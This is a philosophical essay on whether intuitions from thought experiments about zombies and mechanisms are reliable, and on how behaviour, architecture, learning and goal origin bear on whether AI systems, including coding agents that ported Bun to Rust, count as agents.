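Adleberg argues that many thought experiments discourage readers from seeing a mind. Searle describes a man, a list of rules and slips of paper, Leibniz describes parts pushing one another, and Block describes tiny people doing the work of a brain. Each author explains what the system does by how its parts interact. Adleberg thinks that readers who have such an explanation no longer look for an agent and, if the AGENCY model is right, won't think the system is conscious either. She argues as follows:

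1. Describing a system as a mechanism influences whether people think it could be conscious.
2. Whether someone describes it as a mechanism has no bearing on whether it is conscious.
3. So people's reactions to systems described as mechanisms are not a reliable guide to whether those systems are conscious.

She compares these reactions to moral judgements made in a foul-smelling room. People condemn others more severely there, although the smell has nothing to do with what anyone did.

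Adleberg ran no experiments, so her first premise depends on other people's. In 2007 Eddy Nahmias and colleagues gave people stories that explained a character's behaviour either by brain processes or by thoughts, desires and plans. People who read the brain version were less likely to say that the character had free will or was morally responsible. Anthony Jack and colleagues scanned the brains of people reasoning about other people's mental states or about physical puzzles, such as where a flare fired from a moving snowmobile would land. Reasoning about mental states increased activity in one network of brain regions and reduced it in another, and the physical puzzles had the opposite effect.

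This evidence is suggestive but indirect. Nahmias's characters were people, and readers can doubt that a person acted freely without doubting that she acted. The brain scans suggest that it is hard to think about mechanisms and motives at the same time, but readers of philosophy have time to think about one and then the other. Adleberg proposed a better test, in which everyone would read the same description of the Chinese Room. Some would see pictures of the man consulting his rules, and others would see pictures of the room from outside as it conversed with Chinese speakers. If she is right, the second group should be more willing to attribute feelings to the room.

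Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, ran an experiment with some of the same features. They assigned 470 US adults without special knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. One video explained how language models generate text, another presented the models as tools, and the third as possible companions with intentions of their own. Everyone then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, including having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. Viewers of the companion video gave higher ratings than everyone else, and the other two videos made no clear difference. The researchers found the same pattern nine months later with 604 people.

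On the face of it, this counts against Adleberg, since explaining the mechanism didn't make people attribute less to language models. The machine video did have some effect, because its viewers in the second study relied less on logically inconsistent answers. But many participants may already have thought of language models as machines, which would have left the video little to change. Adleberg's claim is about systems that readers first meet as mechanisms, and it might still be true of those. The companion video's result is more worrying, because the video raised people's ratings without telling them about anything new that the models could do.

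Adleberg's second premise also needs care when we apply her argument to agency. The mere fact that someone has described a machine's workings is irrelevant to whether it acts, but the workings themselves may be relevant. When we find out that the replaying robot's sensors are disconnected, we learn that it doesn't guide itself to the lamp. A reader can check whether she is responding to the workings or only to the fact that they have been described by imagining a different mechanism. If connecting the sensors changes her mind, she is responding to something relevant. If a description of any mechanism, including her own neurons, would persuade her that the thing doesn't act, her reaction isn't evidence about the robot.

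### What the word "zombie" adds

A single loaded word can also change people's judgements. In *Zombie Intuitions*, Fischer and Sytsma asked people to imagine that scientists scan a person and build a molecule-by-molecule copy that behaves just like the original. The story ended with the statement that "all is dark inside". Half the participants read about a "zombie" and half about a "duplicate", with the rest of the story unchanged.

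Of the 638 people recruited, 247 passed the attention and comprehension checks, and 188 of these fully accepted that the copy had the same kind of brain and behaved the same way. For each feature, the table gives the percentage of those 188 who denied that the copy would have it.

| What they denied | "Zombie" (93 people) | "Duplicate" (95 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious experiences | 32% | 20% |
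| An inner life with feelings and emotions | 40% | 20% |
| Sentience and experience of its surroundings | 31% | 16% |
| Something it would feel like to be it | 31% | 22% |

The last difference could be chance, and the first would miss the usual threshold for significance in a two-sided test. The other two are fairly convincing. Fischer and Sytsma attribute them to what they call linguistic salience bias. When one meaning of a word is much more familiar than the others, readers can't fully suppress the ideas that go with it, even if the context rules them out. Film zombies have no inner life, so the word makes it easier to accept that the copy has none.

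Film zombies move slowly, have lifeless faces and lack free will. Participants agreed more that the copy had such traits when the story called it a "zombie", even though the story also said that it behaved just like the original person. The effect was small, but it means that a few more people may deny that a zombie acts because they are partly picturing film zombies. Dennett suspected this influence, and it is a good reason to use a different word in the thought experiment.

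Fischer and Sytsma go further and conclude that people without philosophical training cannot conceive of philosophical zombies in the sense that Chalmers's argument needs. They point out that only 15 to 20 per cent of participants denied consciousness to the "duplicate" on the three clearest questions. But the participants said what they thought the copy would be like, not whether the story made sense. Someone who expects an exact copy of a person to have feelings may still find no contradiction in a copy that has none. The researchers chose this indirect method because an earlier test suggested that untrained people don't clearly understand the concept of conceivability, but that may be a reason not to ask them about conceivability at all.

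### Philosophers disagree too

The 2020 PhilPapers survey put about a hundred philosophical questions to philosophers who publish in English. On zombies, 16 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that they are inconceivable, 37 per cent that they are conceivable but impossible, and 24 per cent that they are possible. The remaining 23 per cent gave other answers. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 1,785 completed the survey, so the respondents may not be typical.

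Philosophers agree more than the four figures suggest. About 61 per cent think that zombies are at least conceivable. They disagree most about whether zombies are also possible, and many answer that question based on their views about physicalism. These are considered opinions from people who know the arguments, so the split doesn't show that philosophers have different first reactions to the case.

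Disagreement gives the juror a reason to be less confident. If three experienced doctors disagree about an X-ray, their patient learns that it is hard to read, although there may still be a definite answer about whether the bone is broken. Similarly, a juror with no special insight into zombies should not be nearly certain about them when so many well-informed people disagree with her.

The survey did not ask whether zombies act, but its question about beliefs and desires is relevant because that verdict depends largely on one's theory of belief. Of those who answered, 47 per cent favoured representational theories, 32 per cent dispositional theories and only 7 per cent phenomenal theories, on which beliefs and desires are a matter of experience. These figures suggest that most philosophers hold theories that allow a zombie to have beliefs. The exact number is unclear because Smithies's theory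 is both dispositional and tied to experience, so his supporters might have chosen either answer.

### Doubts about imagined cases

In the same survey, half the respondents counted intuition-based philosophy among the most useful or important methods, while 29 per cent rejected it. One longstanding complaint is that the cases leave out too much. In *Real People* (1988), Kathleen Wilkes discussed a world in which people split in two like amoebas. She argued that we can't say what would become of personal identity there until we know how often people split and whether they can predict or prevent it. Cases about agency have similar gaps. Thoughts about what is in his blind field simply come to Block's superblindsight patient. Whether he reaches for the glass for a good reason may depend on how often such thoughts have been right and whether he knows how often they have been.

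Dennett worries more about the details that a thought experiment includes. He called Searle's room an "intuition pump", a story that makes a conclusion feel obvious by directing attention to some features and away from others. He doesn't object to all such stories, but recommends varying their details to see which details produce the reaction. Searle's readers probably picture a man with a few baskets of cards. A program that could converse like a native speaker would need an enormous number of rules, and a man following them by hand might take years to produce one reply. If the room seems more likely to understand Chinese when we imagine it answering at normal speed, the slowness was influencing our judgement, and Searle would have to explain why speed should matter.

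Edouard Machery argues in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017) that philosophers' cases tend to be unusual, to separate features that normally occur together, and to include distracting narrative details. People learned to apply their concepts to ordinary cases, so their judgements about unusual ones may be unreliable. For example, most English speakers are sure that the plural of "mouse" is "mice" when they mean the animal, but hesitate when they mean the computer accessory. Zombies behave like humans but lack human experience, although the two have always seemed to go together in the people we meet. Machery concludes that philosophers should suspend judgement about most such cases.

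His diagnosis seems right, but his remedy has a drawback. In an ordinary greeting, the woman's intention, her guidance and her feeling of moving all occur together, so only an unusual case can show which of them makes the greeting an action. With clinical cases such as DF's card-posting, we don't have to guess what would happen, but we still have to decide whether to call it action.

Inferring that something is possible because it is conceivable raises a separate problem. Fischer and Sytsma note a trade-off between notions of conceivability. Many things are conceivable if that means only that they contain no obvious contradiction, but this is weak evidence that they are possible. The inference is safer if "conceivable" means that no contradiction would appear even after perfect reflection, but it is then much harder to know that zombies qualify. Although the argument about agency does not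 need this inference, anyone who describes a nonconscious agent can still overlook a contradiction.

### Three defences

Some philosophers reply that they are better at judging such cases than the people in psychologists' experiments. Adleberg attributes a version of this reply to Timothy Williamson, who compares philosophers' skill at thought experiments with scientists' skill at real ones. She knows of no evidence that philosophers' intuitions about consciousness are more reliable, and suspects that their existing theories may bias them. Fischer and Sytsma add that professional philosophers have shown framing effects of the kind that salience bias predicts. Philosophers also never find out whether their judgement about a zombie's agency was correct, whereas a radiologist eventually learns whether a shadow was a tumour. But training may well help people to notice ambiguities and remember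 what a case stipulates, which would prevent at least some of the errors that Dennett complains about.

Williamson gives a more general defence in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007). He argues that we judge imagined cases with our ordinary ability to work out what would be true if something else were, not with a special faculty of intuition. A walker who sees a rock roll downhill and stop against a bush can tell that it would have reached the lake if the bush had not been there. We use the same ability when we judge that someone in a philosopher's story would lack knowledge. Anyone who distrusts all thought experiments must therefore explain why she trusts everyday judgements like the walker's.

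This defence works better for some cases than for others. The walker knows a good deal about rocks and slopes. We also know a good deal about frightened people, so we can tell that Davidson's climber would have lost his grip even if he had decided a moment earlier to hold on. Our knowledge of people helps much less with a zombie, because nobody has ever observed a case in which experience disappears and everything else stays the same.

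Herman Cappelen, in *Philosophy without Intuitions* (2012), and Max Deutsch, in *The Myth of the Intuitive* (2015), deny that philosophers rely on intuitions as evidence. They argue that philosophers usually give reasons for their verdicts on thought experiments, and that critics should examine those reasons instead of surveying people's reactions. Davidson's Swampman, one of the cases Adleberg thinks are rigged, is an example. Lightning turns a dead tree into an exact copy of Davidson, which moves into his house and greets his friends. Adleberg says that readers deny that it has a mind because they first meet it as a collection of particles. But Davidson's reason is that the copy can't recognise his friends because it has never met them. We can dispute that reason without knowing how anyone reacts to the story.

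Reasons have to stop somewhere, though. If we ask why nobody can recognise a person they have never met, Davidson can appeal to a theory of what makes a thought about one thing rather than another, and we can then ask why we should accept that theory. At some point he may be able to say only that a claim seems right. Cappelen and Deutsch can fairly say that this is true of every subject, and that a judgement supported by a theory is in a better position than one with no support.

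### Where the agency debate relies on bare judgement

We draw the contrast between a woman raising her hand and a magnetic pulse raising it for her by judging cases, but it has plenty of other support. Wong says it fits what acting feels like, matters to whether we hold someone responsible, and agrees with a distinction scientists draw. Hardly anyone disputes it, and people would still draw it if the cases were worded differently.

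The judgement about Frankfurt's spider is less reliable. The spider has eyes and moves in a distinctive way, so on the AGENCY model people would be inclined to see it as an agent whether or not it was one. Frankfurt can argue that the spider guides its legs, but people may be relying on that first impression when they attribute the guidance to the spider rather than to a mechanism inside it. The idly tapping foot has no such cues, and people classify it according to their theories, so a confident reaction to it would be weak evidence of how it should be classified.

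The dispute over whether a zombie could act for reasons depends mostly on argument. Semler and List rely on accounts of belief and desire that don't mention experience, while Smithies relies on a theory of what makes beliefs rational. Evidence that the word "zombie" sways readers does little to weaken their arguments, because they could make the same points about a "duplicate". Reactions to cases still matter to the defence of those theories. For example, someone who feels sure that Strawson's rooted Weather Watchers have beliefs will find it harder to accept that beliefs must be able to guide behaviour.

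The dispute about moral agency relies most on bare judgement. Véliz's main premise is that nothing can matter to a being that feels nothing. Her evidence from psychopaths is weak, and much of the premise's appeal comes from how empty such a being's choices seem when we try to imagine them. Semler asks readers to imagine a nonconscious agent that wants a stranger to be well off, and many will feel that its help has a moral motive. Adleberg's proposed experiment could be adapted to test how much these reactions depend on the way a case is presented. All participants would read that a robot without feelings visits a lonely neighbour every day, along with the same explanation of how it works. Some would also see a diagram of its circuits, and others a picture of it at the neighbour's door.

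## What would show that an actual machine is an agent?

Describing a case more carefully may improve our judgement of what agency requires, but it can't show whether a particular robot meets the requirement. For that we need a further premise about the robot itself, which someone has to check. Wong thinks researchers can check it by watching what a machine does or by finding out how it works.

### Watching it and looking inside

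Wong compares the behavioural approach to that of a field biologist studying an unknown species. She can't cut the creature open, so she watches it, perhaps interacts with it, and asks whether it seems to do things or whether things merely happen to it. The architectural approach resembles physiology. Researchers start with systems they accept as agents, work out how those systems are organised, and look for the same organisation elsewhere.

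Some theories that seem unrelated to physiology are architectural on this account. Anscombe held that an action is intentional if and only if the agent is in a position to say, from her own point of view, why she did it. Only a being that can reason could meet this condition, so it limits what an agent's internal structure can be. Tyler Burge requires much less. He allows that some single-celled organisms act, if their behaviour comes from capacities that coordinate the whole organism and not just from one of its parts.

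On the behavioural side, Wong treats the Turing test as a test of agency as well as of thought, because thinking a problem through is something a person does. Dennett's intentional stance also applies to things that can't talk. An engineer could predict a thermostat's behaviour from the physics of its circuit (the physical stance) or, more easily, from knowing that it was designed to keep a room warm (the design stance). Someone watching a mouse run from a cat can best predict the mouse by supposing that it has seen the cat and is afraid of it (the intentional stance), even if they know nothing about mouse brains. Dennett thinks that even a Martian who could calculate everything from the laws of physics would miss a real pattern, which is that frightened mice differ in countless physical details but behave alike because they are frightened.

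People who judge by behaviour find agents too easily, as Heider and Simmel's viewers did when they saw them in moving triangles, while those who judge by architecture may mistake features of familiar agents for requirements on all agents. Wong therefore wants evidence about both behaviour and architecture.

Knowing everything a machine does and how it works won't always settle whether it is an agent. Two people who agree on all of this may still disagree about whether an agent needs a central controller, and inspecting the machine further won't resolve that disagreement.

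### The machine that looks everything up

Block gave the best-known reason for looking inside a machine in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He imagined a machine whose makers have written out every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When the user types something, the machine finds a conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next line. It would pass a Turing test of that length. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own and only relays its makers' intelligence.

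The list would be enormous. Suppose the makers use a vocabulary of 10,000 (10⁴) words and exchanges of 100 words, which take less than a minute to say. Each of the 100 places can hold any of 10⁴ words, so there are (10⁴)¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible exchanges. Most would be gibberish, but even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, 10¹⁰⁰ exchanges would remain, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

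Nobody could build this machine, because no computer could store its table. That doesn't matter if the claim under test is that the right behaviour is enough, by definition, for thought or agency. But it does mean that a real chatbot can't be such a table and must produce its replies from a far more compact system, though this doesn't show that the system includes beliefs or goals.

Suppose the table machine is helping a user plan a holiday. She says she has less money than she thought, and it suggests a cheaper hotel. It seems to be pursuing a goal in light of new information, but nothing in it keeps track of her budget. Its makers allowed for the change when they filled in the table, with one entry for a conversation in which she mentions the money and another for a conversation in which she doesn't.

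Suppose a machine stores a figure for the user's holiday budget, lowers it when she says she has less money, and uses it to compare hotels. It seems more plausible that this machine is planning her holiday than that Block's table is, although we know how both work. That difference would be hard to explain if, as Adleberg might suspect, we denied agency to the table only because Block has described its workings.

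### When does an explanation need an agent?

List offers his three conditions (intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control) as a checklist for free will in AI systems. For each condition, he asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to think that the system meets it. Only the first condition is explicitly about being an agent, but this way of checking is useful for agency too.

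We could describe a simple chess computer as considering its options and choosing the one it likes best, or as a device with a fixed rule that takes each position to the next. Because the second description works as well as the first, List thinks we shouldn't call the computer a choice-making agent. He says the same about a thermostat. People are different, because we often can't explain how they vote or what they buy without mentioning what they want. If an AI system were so complex that we couldn't practically explain its behavior without treating it as an agent, List would call it an agent too.

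But which explanations are feasible depends partly on who is explaining. Someone playing against a strong chess program can't follow its calculations, but she can predict some of its moves by supposing that it wants to protect its king. A slower program of the same design might be simple enough to follow. It would be odd if only the strong program were an agent, just because we can't follow its calculations. List treats the success of an explanation as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in, so he can say that the evidence is misleading here, but he then needs some other way to find that out.

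Block's table makes the problem worse. "It wants to find her a hotel she can afford" is a far shorter explanation than a record of every sensible conversation, so the table seems to pass the explanatory test easily. List's condition of causal control, which requires that inner states make the difference to what the system does, handles the table better. If an engineer changes one entry in the table, one reply changes in one conversation. If she changes the stored budget in the second machine, the hotel, flights and restaurants all change to match. That is good evidence that the stored figure works as a belief about money, at least on a functional account of belief, and she can get it only by intervening inside the machine.

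Requiring alternative possibilities adds less to the test. List argues that explaining a system as an agent already assumes that it had options. If we ask why a driverless car went through a junction instead of stopping, a good answer has to treat stopping as something the car could have done.

Many AI systems do nothing until someone prompts them. The philosopher Sven Nyholm concludes that we should regard what they do as a collaboration with the people who start and supervise them. List replies that such a system may be an agent only while it is carrying out a task, and compares it to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant. He seems right that needing a prompt doesn't rule out agency. A firefighter who sleeps until the alarm rings is no less an agent when she drives to the fire. But she was already an agent before the alarm rang, and List's reply doesn't show that a chatbot is ever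 an agent.

### Grading instead of sorting

A yes-or-no answer may hide important differences between systems. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) profiles each system on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct effect on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. A chess program might score higher than a robot vacuum cleaner on planning but lower on direct effect on the world.

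Joyce Chai, a computer scientist, and Peter Railton have a similar idea in *Agency in Humans and AI*, where they list seven capacities:

- representing the environment, oneself and the behaviours available
- having goals, and using resources to pursue them
- assigning expected values to possible behaviours
- selecting and starting a behaviour on that basis
- planning sequences of actions and monitoring progress
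- learning from the difference between what one expected and what happened
- doing all this more or less without outside control

They give modest profiles to a vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and to the larva of a sponge, which has no proper nervous system but swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. They see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as we remember how limited its agency is. A grain of sand carried by a current might follow the same path as the larva, but the larva uses what it detects to find its way.

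Profiles make comparisons easier, but they don't settle how much is enough for agency. Some old disputes also affect the scores. Someone who agrees with Smithies that beliefs are dispositions to make conscious judgments will give every nonconscious machine a zero for acting for reasons, however well it plans. A high score on a test also isn't always evidence of the capacity the test is named after. Wong points out that "agency benchmarks" consist of tasks, such as planning a trip, that would involve agency if a person did them. We can't assume that they also involve agency when a machine does them, since that is what we are trying to find out.

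### Does learning show that a system has goals?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system produces an output, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to produce outputs that lead to high rewards. Patrick Butlin argues in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024) that such systems satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency. Some of them use a model of their environment to work out where different outputs would lead, and he thinks these systems can also do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

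To see why the model matters, imagine a delivery robot that has learned to turn left at the end of a corridor to reach its charger. Someone moves the charger to the right and updates the robot's map. If the robot has learned only a habit, it keeps turning left until enough failures weaken the habit. If it uses the map to look ahead, it turns right the first time. That right turn depends on a state that represents the charger's location and another that sets the charger as the target, much as Larry's trip to the barber depends on a belief about Gus and a desire for a haircut.

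The way a system was trained is weak evidence of what it aims at now. Wong notes that ChatGPT's training includes reinforcement learning from people's ratings of its answers, which would appear to give it goals of a sort. But although rewards changed the network during training, the finished network may not represent those rewards or try to obtain them. Evolution favoured people who liked sweet food because sugar helped them survive, yet people rarely eat cake in order to survive. To find out whether a trained network has a goal or a collection of habits, researchers need something like the test with the charger.

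Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, also think behaviour is a poor guide, because a good poker player may lose through bad luck and very different mechanisms can produce the same performance. They distinguish three classes by how a system transforms its input. In the formulas, I is the input, R is the response and ε is random noise.

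- Class I systems react without memory: R(t) = α(t)I(t) + ε(t). The factor α may vary over time, but not because of the input. Their example is a simple thermostat.
- Class II systems have memory but process information by a fixed rule, T: R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t). Their example is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it received earlier.
- Class III systems also change the rule as a result of their own responses: Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ, and then Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ), where G is the procedure that updates the rule.

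Kagan and colleagues simulated one device of each class and fed it a regularly alternating signal. The thermostat's response followed the signal at once, and the memristor's lagged behind it in the same way on every cycle. The response of the Class III device, a memristor that adjusted its own sensitivity, drifted from one cycle to the next. Kagan and colleagues claim that only Class III systems can be agents, but not that all of them are. That is wise, because few people would call the adjustable memristor an agent in any rich sense.

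The proposal lets an engineer measure these things without deciding what has a mind, but she must first decide what belongs to the rule and what belongs to the memory. In a Class III system, T changes while G stays the same. If she counts the current T as part of the system's memory, the system follows a fixed rule and falls into Class II. The same problem arose with the spam filter, which is adaptable at the user's level but may not be at the engineer's.

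The choice matters for language models. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and these usually stay fixed while people use it. But what a user writes early in a conversation affects how the model responds to what she writes later. Someone who looks only at the weights will put the model in Class II, while someone who counts the conversation as part of the rule may put it in Class III.

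An agent also may not have to be in Class III at every moment. If a drug stopped every lasting change in a woman's brain for ten minutes, she could presumably still make a cup of tea on purpose. Kagan and colleagues could answer that she keeps the capacity to adapt while the drug stops her from using it, or that her brain is still adjusting itself in briefer ways. The first answer would make their condition harder to measure, because an engineer would have to find out what a system could do as well as what it is doing.

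### What became of the doubts about ChatGPT

Wong applied both approaches to ChatGPT, using tests from 2024 and earlier. In one of them, by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time and real people for human 67 per cent of the time. Wong concluded that ChatGPT had come close to passing the Turing test without convincing researchers that it was an agent. One reason he gave was that it struggled with visual puzzles based on François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). These show a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In people, general abilities such as conversation depend on specific ones such as abstraction, so a system that could converse but not abstract looked suspicious.

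Later results have weakened that reason. In 2025 Jones and Bergen asked judges to talk to a person and a program at the same time and say which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, the judges chose it 73 per cent of the time. In *GPT-5.6 Series* (July 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzle competitions, reported a score of 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-2 is related to the set of puzzles Wong discussed but is not the same set, so the score doesn't measure progress on those puzzles.

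Another reason Wong gave was that nobody understood how ChatGPT's architecture produced its abilities, and these scores don't address that. They also don't show whether the machine works out a solution, as a person does when she reasons, or whether the solution merely comes to it. The answer may be the same either way, so we need to know what directs the process that produces it.

### Whose goals are they?

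Many people think a machine can't be an agent because it pursues only the goals someone has given it. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) develop this objection in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*. They count a bacterium as an agent because it keeps adjusting to its surroundings in order to survive. They argue that current AI systems lack even this basic kind of agency because they work within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives". They allow that a system could have basic agency without being conscious.

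Similarly, Cossette-Lefebvre holds that AI systems fall short of agency because others assign their goals. At the same symposium, according to Facal, Clémence Bergerot, who works on reinforcement learning, proposed three criteria for agency: an agent is distinct from its environment, can influence it, and pursues outcomes that matter to the agent itself. She found rudimentary forms of all three in reinforcement learning. But because designers set a system's goals and the boundary between it and its environment, she concluded that current systems have only limited agency.

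The simplest version of the objection runs as follows:

1. An agent must have goals of its own.
2. A goal that someone else has assigned is not one's own.
3. People assign all of a machine's goals.
4. So a machine is not an agent.

The third premise is too strong, because many AI systems form subgoals. For example, a passenger tells a driverless taxi where to go, and the taxi decides to change lanes. The objector can reply that changing lanes only serves the passenger's goal, but the objection then depends on the second premise.

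That premise is doubtful. A removal man who carries a piano upstairs because a customer asked him to is certainly acting. The objector may say that he adopted the customer's goal to serve one of his own, such as earning a living, whereas the taxi has no further goal. But the removal man didn't choose to want food, just as the bacterium didn't choose to pursue survival. Requiring a machine to have chosen its goals would therefore hold it to a stricter standard than people, which Sebo warns against.

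Sebo's warning shows that a goal can come from outside and still be one's own, but not that machines and people relate to their goals in the same way. A woman whose parents raised her to be a violinist can come to resent the violin and give it up. Formosa and colleagues make this sort of reflection part of autonomous agency, which they distinguish from basic agency. An autonomous agent sets its own goals, has a decent range of options, and can examine and revise its values. They borrow Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit, who still acts when he drinks a drop of water but has almost no autonomy, because his only choice is whether to drink it now or later.

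They also compare AI systems to people whom an oppressive society has taught what to value. This comparison counts against their position on basic agency. Someone raised to believe that she must always obey her husband may lack autonomy, but she is still an agent when she cooks his dinner. If AI systems are like her, we should doubt their autonomy and not their ability to act.

Bergerot's phrase "matter for the agent itself" suggests a better objection, which doesn't depend on where a goal came from. But "matter" can be understood in different ways. If an outcome matters only when it helps keep an organism alive, the bacterium qualifies and the taxi doesn't. If outcomes matter only to something that can feel, as Véliz holds, the taxi probably fails, but so may the bacterium. If a system only has to rank outcomes and act to bring about the better ones, the taxi may pass. Knowing that an engineer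 wrote the goal into the system doesn't help us choose between these accounts.

### Coding agents at work on Bun

Coding agents are systems that use a language model to read and edit files, run programs and look at the results. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how such agents ported Bun, his program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, to the programming language Rust under one engineer's direction. Porting a large program is a much better test case than answering a single question, as a chatbot might, because it takes many steps and each can go wrong.

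The useful evidence of agency is in how the agents did the work, because the finished code shows very little. A short script could produce the same Rust code by repeating the agents' recorded edits on a fresh copy of the old program, but it would be like the robot that replays its motor commands on the way to the lamp. If an agent's change makes a test fail, and the agent reads the error, finds the cause and tries something else, then it is guiding the work in roughly Frankfurt's sense. The engineer could check this by renaming a file halfway through, or breaking a tool that the agent relies on, and seeing whether it finds another way.

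The record can also help show who did the planning. An engineer who says only "port this to Rust" leaves the agents to divide up the task and decide what to do first. If she approves every step and supplies every correction, Nyholm's description of a collaboration led by a human fits better. Most projects will fall between these extremes, and Dung's profile suits them because planning and autonomy are matters of degree. We also have to decide whether we are grading a single agent or the group. A single agent might forget a decision that the group keeps in a shared file, in which case the group would score higher on long-term planning than any of its members.

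Evidence that an agent acts for reasons is harder to get. One test, based on Anscombe's condition, is to ask it why it changed a particular line. It will probably give a sensible answer, for example that the old version could read past the end of a list. But a language model can write a sensible explanation of almost any change, including one it didn't make. The answer is good evidence only if the problem with the list caused the change. People sometimes invent reasons too, so the same doubt can arise about the engineer.

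Inspection could reveal more about a machine than about a person because, as *Agency in Humans and AI* notes, we can probe artificial networks in ways we can't probe other people. Suppose researchers find an inner state that seems to represent "this test is failing". They could switch it off while the test still fails and see whether the agent stops working on the problem. Then they could switch it on when the test has passed and see whether the agent starts looking for a fault. If the agent's edits, reports and plans all changed accordingly, the state would meet List's condition of causal control. If only the wording of its reports changed, the state would do little to cause the agent's edits to the code.

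The table below sets out how some of the possible verdicts depend on inspection and on consciousness.

| Question about the coding agents | Would we have to look inside? | Does the answer depend on consciousness? |
|---|---|---|
| Do they guide their work? | Mostly not; we can interfere and watch | No |
| Do they plan? | Partly, to tell a plan from a habit | No |
| Do they act for reasons? | Yes | Yes for Smithies, no for Semler and List |
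| Do they maintain themselves as living things do? | Hardly; they have no metabolism | No |
| Are they moral agents? | Yes | Yes for Véliz, no for Semler |

Someone who accepts Barandiaran's metabolic definition can therefore already say that the coding agents aren't agents, without checking any logs or considering what they feel. Someone who requires only guidance towards a goal could conclude that they are, given good logs and a few well-chosen disturbances. If their inner states passed the tests of causal control, List could say that they edit the code for reasons. A follower of Smithies could accept all these results and still want to know whether the coding agents are conscious.
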